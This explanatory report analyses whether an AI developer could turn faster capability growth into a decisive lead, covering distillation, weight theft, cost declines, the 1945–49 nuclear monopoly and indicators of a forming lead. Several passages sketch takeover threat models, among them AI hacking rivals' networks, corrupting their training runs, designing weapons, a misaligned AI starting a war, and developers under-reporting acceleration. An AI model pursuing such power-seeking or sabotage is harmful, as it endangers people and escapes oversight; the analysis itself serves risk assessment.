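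In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits one large jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This would be a smaller acceleration, but the lead in ability would still grow. At the recent trend dprkay uses, 29 index points a year, a six-month lead equals 14.5 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's comparison. At the earlier pace, it was about half that.

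OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI credits the speedup mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

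A critic, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so the gains from two years of research arrived at once. The longer record gives this some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of about 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by a little over 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, the steep fall came partly from OpenAI catching up with its delayed plans, and it may not last.

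An earlier acceleration in AI progress did not produce a runaway leader. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Over the next ten months, the record among non-reasoning models changed hands five times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of the four measures it examines (the exception is a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools). It links the speed-up to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, methods that several companies adopted within months of one another. A method that stayed secret would be more likely to produce a lasting lead.

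Money could widen a gap too, because a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If those rates continued, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's every year. But tenfold growth can't continue for long, and a company that is behind can buy chips with investors' money before it has revenue of its own.

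### How followers catch up

A follower can avoid repeating some of the leader's research by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters later reported that, according to one US official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

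Distillation works best against a company that sells its newest model. Suppose copying takes three months and ability doubles every three months. If the leader releases each model immediately, the copier has half the leader's ability. If the leader first keeps each model to itself for six months, the copier is nine months behind and has an eighth of the leader's ability. Secrecy therefore protects a lead, but the leader gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips.

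The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. For hacking, the middle of AISI's 2025 range is a lag of eight months. With that lag, the closed models would be 1.6 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 6.3 times as capable if it doubles every three months. A lag that looks small today could therefore become serious if progress speeds up, even if the lag gets no longer.

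Thieves could close the gap quickly by stealing the leading model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. TechTrenches reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining partly to guard against such theft. The thief wouldn't get the company's staff, chips or plans for the next model. If the thief didn't improve the model while the leader's ability doubled every three months, the stolen model would have a quarter of the leader's ability after six months. But a stolen model that is good at AI research could help the thief improve it. Theft may restore a balance between two rivals but leave the less careful one with a dangerous system.

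Falling costs make AI's abilities more widely available. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that takes $1 million of computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. But the leader's costs would fall too, so after a year it could run about 13 times as many copies of the same model on the same budget. Cheap access to last year's abilities greatly helps a hospital fix known flaws in its software, but it may be of little use against attacks that only this year's model can devise.

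### Why ability might not become power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful AI methods don't quickly change the world by themselves. Somebody has to turn them into products, organisations have to adopt the products and rearrange their work, and regulators may have to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They describe software for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations cautious. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On this view, even a very capable AI would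 have little power until people gave it control of something important.

Physical work also limits how much AI can speed things up. Suppose a new weapon would normally take six years to design and four to build and test. If AI made design 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over four years. A rival six months behind in AI would notice the factories and might sabotage them or finish its own version six months later.

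This argument applies better to hospitals than to AI companies, which don't need a regulator's approval to use a new model in their own research. Anthropic's staff were already using models that nobody else had. Armies are usually slow to buy equipment, but a government that expects to lose a war without AI is likely to accept more risk than a hospital would.

Hacking could also avoid the delay, because the victims have already connected their power stations, banks and weapons to computers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to break into AISI's hardened network. Breaking into a country's networks wouldn't by itself give an intruder control of the country, since engineers can disconnect machines and soldiers can defend buildings. But a leader with a six-month advantage might not need that control. It could corrupt its rivals' training runs or steal their research, which might make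 its advantage last much longer.

Physical limits matter more for weapons than for hacking, though Planned Obsolescence suggests that a company with sole access to a vast superintelligent workforce might quickly develop weapons that could threaten the US military. The company would have to test and manufacture them, preferably in secret. A company with few factories might find this harder than designing the weapons. Having many robots or a government's support would make it easier.

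The same post describes how a leader might gain power without attacking anyone. If only the best AI could stop attacks by other AI, armies and police would have to use it, and a government might end up relying on Claude for protection even against Claude itself. Every office that adopted the system would become more dependent on the company that made it, so adoption wouldn't slow the leader's rise in this case. According to the post, keeping several companies level with one another is an option, but it would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave less time for safety.

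### The nuclear monopoly and older balances

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to dominate the world. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly. The United States had only about 50 bombs that year, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

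The United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon built by then, was therefore not decisive. This supports the view that a technological lead gives its holder power only when combined with enough weapons, the means to deliver them and the political will to use them. But AI might speed up the development of better AI and quietly disable a rival's laboratories, neither of which the bomb could do. If AI ability doubled every three months, a four-year lead would make the leader's systems about 65,000 times as capable as its rival's. The monopoly is also weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which might not share the American government's reluctance to start another war.

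Older history gives less reason to expect that rivals will always combine in time. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered the last of its six main rivals in 221 BC. Threatened states often left the fighting to others, or recognised the main threat too late. Domination was more likely to last where the conqueror could govern the territory it took.

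AI developers and governments could make the same mistakes, particularly if the leader's best models are secret. A shortage of loyal officials limited many conquerors, and AI could do much of those officials' work. Unlike Qin's neighbours, however, several states today have nuclear weapons and could devastate a conqueror even as they lost. Eight cases are enough to refute the idea that a balance always restores itself, but not to estimate how likely a lasting lead is with AI. They also concern human states, which usually had years or decades to respond to a rising power.

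### Signs that a decisive lead is forming

Evidence that a company had a decisive lead would have to show how large the gap was, how it was growing and what practical effects it had, not just a single high score.

| What to measure | A balance is holding if | A decisive lead may be forming if |
|---|---|---|
| How many months the best rival trails, counting unreleased models | The lag is steady or shrinking | The lag is growing while ability doubles faster |
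| How much AI research AI does without people | Several developers are at a similar level | One developer is far ahead and improving much faster |
| Share of the world's AI chips under one company or bloc | Others have far more in total | It approaches everyone else's total |
| Attacks by the newest model on networks that the best rival AI defends | Defenders detect and stop most of them | Nearly all succeed without anyone noticing |
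| Suppliers whose AI could run a country's defences | Several, and switching takes days | One, and nobody can replace it |

Companies would need a common test to measure the first of these. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, though that would still miss gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch how much of the development of new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

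Test reports should also include how much computing the model used. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing on their own models as the public does. A rival with an equally good model but less computing might therefore get much less out of it. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 survey of ways to compare AI agents as spending changes.

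A developer may recognise its own acceleration late, or be reluctant to report it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could catch such errors, but they would have to report often. If ability doubled every three months, the leader's systems would become four times as capable between six-monthly reports.
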